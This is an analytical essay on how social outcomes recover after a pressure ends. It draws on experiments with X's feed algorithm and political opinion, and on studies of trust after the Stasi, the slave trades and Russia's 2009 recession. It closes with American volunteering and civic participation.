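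Epstein's team surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the posts in their two feeds. The algorithmic feed was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, apparently because people often engage with things they disagree with.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) describes a similar comparison, in which researchers showed 806 Twitter users the first ten posts from each feed in February 2023. Posts from the algorithmic feed expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents and left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side. The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. That reduced hostility overall, but mainly because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side.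 Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so the choice of proxy does not account for all of the hostility.

### Two experiments in one

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied American users for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. They paid people who used X at least several times a month to stay on a randomly assigned feed. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed surveys before and after.

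Before the trial, 1,206 of these people used the chronological feed and 3,759 used the algorithmic one. The trial randomly split the chronological users into groups of 580 and 626 and switched one group to the algorithmic feed, to measure the effect of switching the algorithm on. It also randomly split the algorithmic users into groups of 1,841 and 1,918 and switched one group to the chronological feed, to measure the effect of switching the algorithm off.

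| Outcome | Effect of switching on, in percentage points (95% interval) | Effect of switching off, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 (−4.2 to 1.0) |
| Share of Republican policy priorities | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 (−1.2 to 3.1) |
| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 (−3.7 to 1.7) |
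| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 (−4.1 to 2.4) |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 (−2.5 to 3.0) |

The intervals for switching off are approximations calculated from the published p-values. The last row covers only the 2,387 participants who shared their account names. Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The investigations were the criminal cases against Donald Trump.

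With so many outcomes, one or two could look significant by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current news into a single index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. The change seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved.

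Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt about one party than the other. All these estimates were within 0.01 standard deviations of zero. Seven weeks of the algorithm changed opinions on current issues but did not measurably increase hostility between the parties.

A significant effect in one direction and an insignificant one in the other could still be the same size. If switching off reversed switching on, the two effects would add up to about zero. On the combined index they add up to 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for individual questions. For the question on the Trump investigations, the sum is 4.5 points, with an interval of about −1 to 10, which includes zero.

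### The accounts that users kept

Some participants let the researchers record the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. The share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 points higher. The algorithmic feed also had fewer posts from news organisations (11 per cent against 27) and more from political activists (27 per cent against 22). *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) also found a tilt to the right, with the algorithm amplifying the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Its control group was nearly two million accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed.

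People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, an increase of 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). Following an account also puts its posts into the chronological feed. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people assigned to the algorithm contained 9.0 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched (2.6 to 15.5). The interval is wide because few participants supplied this data.

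Switching the algorithm off left these choices in place. People who moved to the chronological feed followed much the same kinds of accounts as people who stayed on the algorithm. They saw more posts from news organisations and fewer from liberal activists, but the share of conservative posts did not change significantly. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why opinions did not move back. Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, stresses that turning the algorithm off did not "reset" what people see.

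This explanation suggests that the pressure never fully stopped, which is the first thing to check when a system fails to recover. The algorithm was off, but accounts it had introduced to users could keep supplying similar posts. The NHS practices that lost a bonus for measuring blood pressure but kept one for controlling it also remained under some pressure.

### Would unfollowing undo it?

A list of followed accounts depends on history, but it does not need feedback to persist. Feedback helps keep a murky lake murky, whereas a user who follows an activist keeps following them until the user unfollows. In principle, a few minutes of unfollowing would restore the old list and with it most of the old chronological feed.

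Even if a user's list were restored, it might not stay that way. If the new accounts had changed the user's opinions, and those opinions led the user to seek out more such accounts, the user might soon follow them again. This loop, if strong enough, could create a second stable state. To test for one, researchers could remove the accounts that users had added under the algorithm, leave the users on the chronological feed, and check which accounts they followed some months later. If the lists stayed as they were before the algorithm and opinions drifted back, a stored setting would be enough to explain the persistence. If users rebuilt the lists, some form of feedback would be involved. Gauthier and colleagues tested neither possibility.

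Opinions could also be slow to recover. If long-time users of the algorithm had a shift of 0.12 standard deviations to lose on the combined index, and the recovery time were one year, they would lose only about 13 per cent of it in seven weeks, or 0.016 standard deviations. The trial could not have detected a change that small, because the interval for the effect of switching off runs from about −0.03 to 0.06. On the same assumption about the size of the shift, the result rules out a recovery time much shorter than six months but is compatible with anything longer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the outside experts praised the experiment's rigour, but two of them questioned what it could show about the long term. Ramón Salaverría of the University of Navarra said that seven weeks cannot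 reveal the effect of years of exposure, and Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid said that nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades.

Another expert, Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the algorithm works by amplifying engaging content, which happened to be conservative in this setting, rather than by persuading people directly. If so, the direction of the shift depends on which posts attract the most engagement at the time. A later change in those posts could push opinions a different way even if removing the algorithm had no effect.

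### Different people in each direction

No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off during the trial. The evidence that it changes opinions comes from switching it on for people who had chosen the chronological feed, and the evidence that removing it changes nothing comes from a different group, who had kept the algorithmic default. The claim that the effect persists therefore assumes that the algorithm had once changed the second group's opinions in the same way.

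Some summaries of the research overstate its findings. A Nature Asia press release, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), describes the effects as persisting "even after users return to a chronological feed", although no participant was observed returning to that feed after the trial switched them to the algorithmic one. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) presents the followed accounts as the explanation for the asymmetry, whereas the paper says only that they help explain it.

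Chronological users were slightly older than users of the algorithm and more likely to have a degree (63 per cent compared with 56) and to use X for serious news (73 per cent compared with 68). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other and found the same asymmetry. They concede that reweighting cannot adjust for traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to react more strongly to the algorithm. In that case, the algorithm might have had little effect on its long-time users, leaving little to reverse when it was switched off.

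The average answers after seven weeks offer some support for persistence:

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Switched on | Algorithm throughout | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

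The people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other three groups, which are similar to one another. This pattern would result if a few weeks of the algorithm produced most of its effect and a few weeks without it undid very little. But people were not randomly assigned to the feeds they began on, so the long-time algorithm users might have held more conservative views regardless of the feed.

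Many of the people who began the trial on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before, which complicates the argument further. Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, and by 2023 users had to actively choose to avoid it. If a first exposure changed opinions permanently, it should already have changed theirs, and switching the algorithm on again should have had little effect. It still had an effect, which suggests that an earlier shift had faded, that the algorithm now promoted different content, or that most of these users had somehow avoided the algorithm before the trial. The first explanation would be evidence against a lasting change.

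A trial with a second stage could answer most of these questions. Researchers would move users of the chronological feed to the algorithm for seven weeks, then return a random half to the chronological feed for several months. A third group would stay on the chronological feed throughout. If the group that returned remained similar to the group still on the algorithm, the effect would have persisted in the same kind of people who first showed it.

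### The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram

The result on X changes how to interpret the best-known earlier experiment. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that in two companion experiments, showing people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts also did not reduce polarized attitudes.

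All three experiments took something away from people who were already used to it, so their results don't establish that these algorithms had little effect on politics. Suppose an algorithm moves opinions by 5 points when people first use it, and removing it for a few months reverses none of the shift. An experiment that removes it will measure an effect of zero, just as it would if the algorithm had never moved anyone. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo, another of the experts who commented on the X study, considers this probably its most significant contribution.

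The experiment on X found both parts of this pattern, since introducing the algorithm had an effect and removing it had none. This makes the Meta result weaker evidence that feed algorithms are politically harmless. It does not show that Facebook's algorithm ever changed anyone's opinions. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different owners, users and content, and the Meta experiment had no group that switched the algorithm on. Facebook's algorithm may have had a lasting early effect or no effect at all.

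If followed accounts preserve the algorithm's influence, leaving a platform, which cuts people off from those accounts, should have a larger effect than changing the order of posts. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarized. In a similar experiment in 2020, reported votes shifted slightly away from Trump, but the shift did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. These results fit the explanation but cannot confirm it, because leaving a platform also removes news, conversations with friends and hours of screen time.

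### Changing the ranking in both directions

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes two trials on X that changed the feed without turning the algorithm off. One showed people fewer posts expressing partisan animosity, and the other showed them more. In answers to questions within the feed, anger fell by 5.1 points with less exposure and rose by 5.1 with more, while sadness fell by 3.7 and rose by 4.4. After the trials, none of the effects on emotions were significant.

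Feelings about political opponents also shifted, by more than two points on a scale from 0 to 100, as Graham reports in The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing*. These trials again tested each direction on different people, so they don't show that the same person would recover fully. But people's feelings seem to respond smoothly to the current feed and to depend little, if at all, on the previous one.

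The contrast with the first experiment may arise because one experiment changed emotions and the other changed opinions on policy. Emotions can change with the posts on the screen, while opinions on policy may also depend on which accounts a person has come to follow. The experiments also measured different things over different periods, so nobody can yet say whether followed accounts explain the contrast.

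A larger experiment suggests that long-time users' attitudes can still change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a test of five alternative ranking methods on 9,386 social media users, recruited between July and October 2024. Four were designed to reduce polarization, and the fifth added news. The experiment found statistically significant effects on polarization, time spent on the platforms, and how often users had positive experiences. Removing an algorithm may therefore achieve less than replacing it with one designed to counter its effects.

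## Trust between strangers after the damage stops

In the trial on X, political opinions moved within seven weeks. Generalized trust usually changes more slowly, and researchers cannot ethically damage it in a whole population to see whether it recovers. They instead study past pressures that have ended, such as a secret police force, a slave trade or a recession, and compare the people hit hardest with those hit less hard.

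### What the survey question measures

Most surveys measure generalized trust with a single question, which asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful in dealing with people. The usual figure for a country or region is the share who choose the first answer.

The survey question is a crude measure of trust. Its two answers are not opposites, since a careful person may still believe that most people are honest. It also does not measure how strongly anyone trusts. The share of people who give the trusting answer can therefore fall a lot after a slight loss of trust if many were close to changing their answer, and may hardly change after a serious loss if few were.

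Respondents also differ in whom they have in mind. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, found that in some countries people who say they trust most people are thinking mainly of people they know. This makes comparisons between countries risky. Comparing the same place over time is safer if the wording and survey method stay the same.

People's answers to survey questions about trust may not match their behaviour. In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues had students play a game in which one player could send money to another, who could then return some of it. Students' answers to the usual trust questions predicted how much they returned better than how much they sent. A person's answer may therefore reflect their own honesty as much as their faith in others.

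The question also does not show whether distrust is a mistake, since a person surrounded by cheats is right to be careful. Low trust can outlast a pressure because people still hold the beliefs they formed under it, or because the people around them have become less trustworthy.

### Stasi informers in East Germany

The Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany, depended on ordinary citizens who secretly reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. In the 1980s it had about 142,000 informers, or 0.84 per cent of the population. The network ended when East Germany joined West Germany in 1990. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, asked whether people from the most heavily watched counties still trusted strangers less in 2003 and 2008.

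A simple comparison gives the opposite answer, since people from counties with more informers were slightly more trusting. The Stasi may have placed more informers where people already trusted and cooperated with one another. To avoid this problem, Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a border between Stasi districts. Each district office decided how to watch its own territory, but districts could not make laws, so these neighbours should have differed mainly in how many informers they had. They also predicted each county's informer density from the other counties in its district and used only the predicted differences. They assigned people to the county where they lived in 1989, even if they had since moved.

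The table gives the estimated effect of raising informers' share of a county's population by one standard deviation, or 0.14 percentage points. The average share is 0.38 per cent. Both figures count only the informers who did the actual spying.

| Comparison | Effect on trust in strangers (standard deviations) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All counties | +0.066 | 0.032 |
| Only counties on district borders | +0.057 | 0.038 |
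| Neighbouring counties across a border | −0.040 | 0.028 |
| The same, adjusted for county characteristics | −0.091 | 0.023 |
| The same, using predicted informer density | −0.098 | 0.034 |

The last estimate has an interval of about −0.16 to −0.03. An effect the size of the estimate would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 46th percentile. This is a small change, though the most heavily watched county had more than eight times the informer density of the least watched. In the journal version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) also conclude that surveillance lowered trust between people for a long time.

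The main threat to the causal claim is that neighbouring counties may have differed in more than surveillance. The estimate more than doubled when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as population, industry and voting in 1933. If neighbouring counties had been alike in these respects, the adjustment should have made little difference. Lichter and colleagues found no significant differences between neighbours, but their tests were too imprecise to rule out moderate ones. For turnout in 1933, the interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.3 standard deviations, which is wide compared with an effect on trust of 0.1.

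It is also unclear whether the pressure had fully ended. A one-standard-deviation increase in informers reduced people's later income by 84 euros a month and increased the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Political interest was already lower just after reunification, while the economic gaps became clear only in the mid-1990s, so Lichter and colleagues think the damage to trust and civic life came first and caused the economic losses. But the survey did not ask about trust in strangers until 2003. By then many people had spent years in worse jobs or without one, which could account for some of the distrust.

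Without a measurement from 1990, nobody can say how fast trust was recovering. The gap of 0.098 could be the whole of the original damage, or what remained of a gap of 0.21 after 15 years if the recovery time was 20 years. Two other findings suggest some recovery. The effects on political interest and engagement were fairly stable until the early 2000s and then shrank somewhat, although by 2005 the survey had lost more than half of its original respondents. The effects were also smaller among respondents' children born from 1974 onwards, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

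### Mistrust a century after the slave trades

Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, studied a much older and longer pressure, the transatlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades. These lasted more than 400 years and had been over for almost a century when researchers asked Africans in a 2005 survey whom they trusted. At first, raiders and armies captured most of the slaves. Later, people began to kidnap, trick and sell members of their own communities, partly because they could exchange slaves for guns to protect themselves.

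In the 1840s a German missionary, Sigismund Koelle, recorded how 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had taken about 40 per cent of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20 per cent. Nunn and Wantchekon see a parallel with East Germany, where a person's best option was often to inform on others.

"The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa" compares members of ethnic groups that lost many people to the slave trades with members of groups that lost few. People from the hardest-hit groups had less trust in their relatives, neighbours, other members of their own group and local government. The survey questions mostly concern people the respondent knows or can identify, so the answers are only indirect evidence about trust in strangers.

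Another possible explanation is that groups whose members already distrusted one another sold more people in the first place. Nunn and Wantchekon calculated that unmeasured differences between groups would have to matter three to eleven times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. They also tested the link using distance from the coast, since groups further inland lost fewer people. In Africa, people whose groups lived further inland are more trusting today, but in Asia and Europe distance from the coast has no significant relation to trust. This makes it less likely that living near the sea lowers trust in general. European contact may still have affected trust on Africa's coast in some other way, although the researchers adjusted for several measures of that contact, including colonial rule.

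They also tried to separate the beliefs people carry with them from the conditions they live in. They used a person's ethnic group to identify what had happened to their ancestors, and their present home to identify what had happened in that place. Both affected trust, but ancestry mattered at least twice as much. Weaker institutions also play a part. When they allowed for how trustworthy people considered their local government, the effect on trust in that government fell by almost half.

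Nunn and Wantchekon give two broad explanations for why the effect has lasted. Some societies may have settled into a stable state of distrust. In one model they cite, distrustful citizens choose institutions that enforce rules weakly, which makes cheating easier, so the next generation learns to distrust. Alternatively, trust may be recovering, but so slowly that the effects of a 400-year shock have not yet worn off.

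Slow recovery alone does not easily explain a loss of trust that lasts a century. With a recovery time of 20 years, less than 1 per cent of the gap would remain after 100 years, and with a recovery time of 50 years, only 14 per cent would. In the stock equation, longer pressure can deepen the loss but does not slow the recovery. If the effect is real, parents must have passed much of their distrust on to their children, or something has kept renewing it.

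### Russian regions after the 2009 recession

The Russian study, unlike the other two, includes a measurement of trust from before the damage. Russia's economy shrank by 8 per cent in 2009, but regions suffered unequally because of the industries they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Ananyev and Guriev (2015) report in *Crisis and Trust* that regions that made capital goods, such as machinery, or depended on oil and gas lost the most income. Because each region's mix of industries was decades old, they could use it to estimate how a fall in income affects trust, separately from how trust affects income.

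*Effect of Income on Trust* (2015), a longer paper than the published article of the same name, estimates that a 10 per cent fall in income lowered the share of Russians who trust others by five percentage points, a fifth of the 25 per cent average. The economy recovered, but by 2014 trust had returned to its earlier level only in regions where it had dropped a little. In regions where it had dropped a lot, it was still 10 points lower than before the crisis. The published article concludes only that the recovery did not fully restore trust.

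The main threat to the estimate is that a region's industries may affect its trust other than through income. For example, young people may leave a town whose machine factory is declining, and their departure may have made those who stay less trusting. Also, despite the national recovery, some people who lost their jobs or savings in 2009 may not have regained them by 2014, so the pressure on them may have continued.

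A loss of trust that persists only where it was large suggests a threshold, but slow recovery can produce the same pattern. With a recovery time of ten years, a region that lost 15 points would still be 9 points down after five years, while a region that lost 3 points would be 2 points down, which a regional survey could easily miss.

Chance may have exaggerated the contrast. If a region's sample before the crisis happened to include unusually many trusting people, its trust would appear to fall sharply and then stay low. With 200 respondents and a true share of 25 per cent, the standard error from sampling alone is 3 percentage points. The Russian result is good evidence that trust can fall quickly and remain low for at least five years, but weak evidence that regions with large losses crossed a threshold.

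### Denmark, reunified Germany and the United States

Trust can also rise substantially over decades. The share of Danes who said that most people can be trusted grew from about 47 per cent in 1979 to about 79 per cent in 2009, or about one percentage point a year, according to *Danish Exceptionalism* (Sønderskov and Dinesen, 2014). The paper attributes the rise to generational replacement, better education and growing trust in state institutions. None of these is the removal of an identified pressure, so the Danish record does not show that lost trust returns.

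The evidence of recovery is weaker in Germany. Rainer and Siedler (2009) found in *Does Democracy Foster Trust?* that East Germans trusted other people less than West Germans did shortly after reunification, and that more than ten years of democracy had not clearly changed this. They link the lack of recovery to the economic setbacks many East Germans experienced after 1990. If they are right, one pressure replaced another, much as scarce capelin continued to hold back the northern cod after fishing fell.

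Nunn and Wantchekon cite research by Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, who found that East Germans' stronger support for government intervention was slowly approaching West German levels and estimated that the difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear. However, trust in strangers may respond to different experiences than opinions about redistribution do.

In the United States, 46 per cent of adults said in 1972 that most people can be trusted, and 34 per cent said so in 2018, according to the General Social Survey. The Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in One Another* (2025) reports 34 per cent again, from a survey in 2023–24. The decline seems to have paused without reversing. Because researchers do not agree on what caused it, nobody can say whether the pressure has ended, so the American record cannot be used to test whether trust recovers afterward.

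### If people form their trust in youth

One explanation for slow change is that people decide in their youth how far to trust strangers and seldom change their minds afterwards. If so, a population's trust changes mainly as older people die and younger people reach adulthood.

Suppose that people's trust is fixed at age 18, that they live to 78, and that every living adult grew up under a pressure that lowered it. Once the pressure ends, each new group of 18-year-olds has normal trust. About one adult in sixty is replaced each year, so average trust closes a third of the gap to its normal level in 20 years and the whole gap in 60. Its recovery time, the time it takes to close 63 per cent of the gap, is about 38 years. Trust would be a slow-recovering stock with only one stable level.

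Recovery takes longer if children learn distrust from their parents. If each generation inherits half of its parents' trust deficit and generations are 30 years apart, about 10 per cent of the original deficit remains after a century. If each inherits four fifths, nearly half remains. Strong inheritance could therefore explain the African result without a second stable state, and it fits the finding that ancestry matters more than place.

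The American decline is slow enough for population replacement to explain it. About three quarters of adults in 2018 would have been newcomers since 1972, so a drop of 12 points requires only that the share of trusting people was about 16 points lower among newcomers than among the people they replaced. The Danish rise is much too fast, because newcomers would make up only half of the adult population after 30 years. If nobody else had changed their mind, the share of trusting people would have had to be 64 points higher among newcomers than among the people they replaced. Even if only 35 per cent of those who died had been trusting, 99 per cent of the newcomers would have had to be trusting.

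Many Danish adults must therefore have become more trusting during their lives. Trust in Russia fell within a few years, so adults there must also have changed their minds. Generational replacement probably helps explain why recovery is slow, but it does not set a fixed limit on how fast trust can recover.

### If people trust only when others do

A second explanation is that people take their cue from one another. Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, describes a model that physicists first used for magnets and that also fits decisions people make partly by watching others. Here the decision is whether to trust. Person *i* trusts if

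f<sub>i</sub> + F + Jm > 0

where f<sub>i</sub> is the person's own inclination to trust, F stands for the outside conditions that everyone faces, such as the honesty of institutions, and m is the average behaviour of the population. If everyone trusts, m is 1, and if nobody does, it is −1. J is the strength of social influence. A pressure on trust lowers F.

When one person stops trusting, m drops a little, and anyone who was only just willing to trust stops too. Bouchaud shows that the average number of people who follow directly is

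g = 2Jρ

where ρ is the density of people on the verge of changing their minds. This is the loop gain again. If inclinations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, ρ is never more than about 0.4/σ, so the gain can exceed 1 only if J is above roughly 1.25σ. Bouchaud prints a critical value of about 2.5σ for this case, but his own equation for the critical point gives half that.

The table shows the percentage of people who trust at two strengths of influence, one below the critical value and one above it. F and J are in units of σ.

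| Outside conditions (F) | Weak influence (J = 0.8) | Strong influence (J = 1.5), trust high before | Strong influence (J = 1.5), trust low before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 89% | 19% |
| 0 | 50% | 86% | 14% |
| −0.05 | 45% | 81% | 11% |
| −0.10 | 39% | 9% | 9% |

When influence is weak, trust recovers as conditions do, but when influence is strong, the curve folds and recovery lags behind conditions. As F declines from 0.10, the share of people who trust strangers slips to 73 per cent, then collapses to 10 per cent when F passes about −0.08. Restoring F to 0.05, where trust stood at 89 per cent during the decline, raises trust to only 19 per cent. Trust recovers fully only after F rises above 0.08.

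The critical value depends on how varied people are. When people have similar inclinations, σ is small and many change their minds at about the same point, so even modest influence can create a fold. Influence can also vary over time. Bouchaud suggests that people look to the crowd more when they are uncertain, so a society might have two stable levels in a crisis and only one in calmer years.

Waiting is unlikely to restore trust in a population stuck at the lower level. In a version of the model where everyone has the same inclination and decisions are partly random, the time the population needs to escape by chance grows exponentially with its size. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, concludes that incentives may have little effect on a society in this position unless they are large. But if people respond mainly to their neighbours, trust can recover in one place and spread outwards, because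 the same influence that held it down now helps to restore it. Bouchaud therefore recommends concentrating help in a few localities when social pressure blocks a beneficial change.

This depends on social influence being strong enough, and nobody has shown that it is for trust between strangers. Bouchaud discusses trust in a section headed "Metaphors", and most of his examples are financial, such as banks that stopped lending in 2008 because other banks had stopped.

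He and a colleague did test for imitation in other behaviour. If people decide independently, a change that takes half as long should be twice as fast at its peak, but if they imitate each other strongly, it should be only about 1.6 times as fast. Falling birth rates and the spread of mobile phones in European countries, and the fading of applause after concerts, all came close to the pattern for strong imitation. But that pattern also appears when imitation is just below the critical value, so even if trust followed it, trust might still have only one stable level.

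### Data that would separate the two explanations

Repeated surveys of the same people would be the most useful way to distinguish the two explanations. If the first is right, people who grew up under the pressure will remain distrustful after it ends, and younger people will not. If the second is right, people of all ages will stay distrustful or recover together. Lichter and colleagues found smaller effects among younger East Germans, which somewhat supports the first explanation, but they had too few respondents born after 1989 to test it properly.

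People who move provide another way to test whether trust forms in youth or depends mainly on other people's behaviour. If it forms in youth, an adult who moves from a distrustful region to a trusting one should remain distrustful rather than adapt. In Africa, ancestry matters more for trust than where a person lives. This favours the idea that trust forms in youth, unless people who move still respond mainly to the behaviour of their own ethnic group.

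An experiment could also estimate the loop gain directly. Many people misjudge how much others trust. Researchers could tell a random half of those who guess too low the true figure, then ask both halves how far they trust strangers. If raising people's estimate of others' trust by 10 points raised their own trust by 3, the gain would be about 0.3, far too low for two stable levels. A rise of more than 10 points would put the gain above 1. A survey message may be less persuasive than months of living among trusting people, so a low estimate would need support from longer studies.

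The strongest evidence for two stable levels of trust would come from regions that now have the same conditions but different histories. If trust forms in youth, the differences in trust between these regions should shrink steadily over the decades. If there are two stable levels, the regions should cluster around a high level and a low one. A temporary programme that raised trust far enough in a low region should also leave it at the high level after the programme ended. The five years of data from Russia are too few for this test.

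### How far these cases apply to proxies

The studies of surveillance, slavery and recession are relevant only to how quickly trust recovers after something has lowered it. They are not evidence that pursuing a measurable target lowers generalized trust, because none of the harms they examine came from optimizing a proxy. The Stasi recruited informers to suppress opposition, slave traders wanted profit, and the Russian recession did not result from anyone pursuing a metric.

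How well trust recovers may still depend on what damaged it. Informers and slave traders taught people that a friend or neighbour could betray them. A school that drills pupils for tests, or a platform that ranks posts by engagement, gives people less reason to fear one another, so any loss of trust might be smaller and quicker to repair. Yet a recession involves no such betrayal either, and in Russia the loss of trust after one lasted at least five years in the regions where it was largest.

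Trust in Denmark rose by about one point a year on average, while its institutions improved and its population became better educated. At that rate, under similarly good conditions, a population might need roughly ten years to regain 10 points of trust.

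## Civic participation and the ability to act together

A population can lose much of its civic capacity while its generalized trust holds up. Neighbours who want to run a food bank or fight a planned landfill need the habit of taking part, an organisation with people who know how to run it, and enough willingness to work with supporters of the other party. These may recover at different speeds. A person can resume a lapsed habit within weeks. An association that dissolves loses its officers, funds and membership list, and someone has to build a new association. Neither party's supporters can restore cooperation between the parties on their own.

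### Volunteering before and after the pandemic

The pandemic provides an unusually sharp test for the habit of taking part, because it stopped a great deal of volunteering at once and then receded. Every two years the US Census Bureau and AmeriCorps, the federal agency for national service, survey Americans aged 16 and over about what they did in the previous year. The U.S. Census Bureau (2024) gives these results:

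| Measure | Before the pandemic | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered through an organisation | 30.0% (2019) | 23.2% | 28.3% |
| Helped neighbours informally | 51.7% (2019) | 50.8% | 54.2% |
| Average hours per volunteer | 96.5 (2017) | – | 70 |
| Median hours per volunteer | 40 (2017) | – | 24 |

The drop in volunteering between 2019 and 2021 was the largest since tracking began more than two decades ago, according to AmeriCorps. Two years later, volunteering had regained three quarters of the loss. If it behaves like a slow-recovering stock, and if the pressure ended at the time of the 2021 survey, its recovery time constant is about 1.4 years. The pressure eased gradually, so the time constant may be shorter. Informal help, such as running errands for a neighbour, hardly fell and then rose above its earlier level, perhaps because no organisation has to arrange it.

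AmeriCorps (2025) describes the 2023 results as renewed engagement. The share of people who volunteered was back to 94 per cent of its pre-pandemic level, but the time they gave had fallen further. If the share in 2017 was close to the 2019 figure, Americans gave about 29 hours per head in 2017 and 20 in 2023, or 68 per cent of the earlier level. The Census Bureau treats the loss of hours as a continuing decline and links it to the growth of occasional volunteering. The pandemic may therefore not have caused the loss, in which case the end of the pandemic would not reverse it.

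The measured recovery also varied widely by state. Volunteering was at or above its 2019 level in 14 states but still more than 5 points below it in 11 others. Sampling error explains part of this spread, since 47,000 respondents divided evenly among the states would give each only about 900. But if every state had been down by the national 1.7 points, sampling error alone would have produced declines of more than 5 points in only a handful of them, so some states probably did recover much more slowly than others.

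Organisations seem to have recovered more slowly than people's interest in helping. After a year of consulting volunteers and community leaders, Points of Light, a charity that promotes volunteering, concluded that interest was strong but that charities lacked the means to bring people in and put them to work (WTOP News, *Points of Light to unveil new strategy*, 2026). It now plans to support the staff who manage volunteers. This would be expected if habits return quickly and trained organisers do not. However, Points of Light raises money for such training, which gives it a reason to reach that conclusion.

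The Census Bureau and AmeriCorps released the 2025 survey on 1 December 2026. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau and AmeriCorps Release 2025 Civic Engagement and Volunteering Survey* (2026) describes what the survey measures but gives no volunteering rate. With a recovery time of 1.4 years, the rate should have reached about 29.6 per cent by 2025. A rate still near 28.3 per cent would suggest that some of the loss was lasting. The survey is large enough to distinguish the two rates, but a low figure would be hard to interpret because the Trump administration made deep cuts to AmeriCorps in 2025, which left charities short of workers and money. As with the northern cod, a second pressure may have begun before recovery from the first was complete.

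### A century of joining and leaving

The pandemic kept people away from organisations that mostly still existed, while the longer American record covers the growth and decline of the organisations themselves. In *The Upswing* (2020), the political scientist Robert Putnam and the writer Shaylyn Romney Garrett follow American life from the end of the nineteenth century to the present. They find that economic equality, cooperation between parties, social ties and a sense of common purpose were all weak around 1900, grew stronger until about the 1960s, and then weakened again. One of their measures is average membership in large national associations with local chapters, as a share of the people each could have recruited. It rose through most of the first half of the twentieth century, apart from a dip in the Depression, peaked around 1960 and then fell for decades.

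The early part of the curve shows that low participation need not be permanent. But the recovery took about sixty years, and people worked to bring it about. Reformers founded new organisations, including Rotary in 1905, the NAACP in 1909 and the Boy Scouts of America in 1910. Nobody can identify a single pressure that kept participation low in 1900 and then ended, so we cannot tell from the series whether participation is a stock that recovers slowly or a system that people pushed out of a second stable state.

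Theda Skocpol, a political sociologist, describes what the country lost in the later decline in *Diminished Democracy* (2003). In the great membership federations, such as fraternal orders, veterans' groups and women's clubs, which had local, state and national levels, ordinary members chaired meetings, kept accounts, ran for office and learned how to persuade people unlike themselves. From the 1960s, professionally staffed advocacy groups took over much of the federations' political role. Many of these groups raise money by mail or from foundations and ask supporters for little more than a cheque. Skocpol attributes the decline partly to educated people, who had often led the federations, moving to organisations that did not need local chapters, and not just to Americans becoming less willing to join. In her account, the training that local chapters gave members disappeared with the chapters.

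If Skocpol is right, the slowest part of civic capacity to recover may be the supply of people who know how to run an organization. A chapter trains its next officers by letting them serve under the current ones. After a generation without chapters, nobody is left to teach, and anyone who wants to restart them has to learn from scratch, as the founders did.

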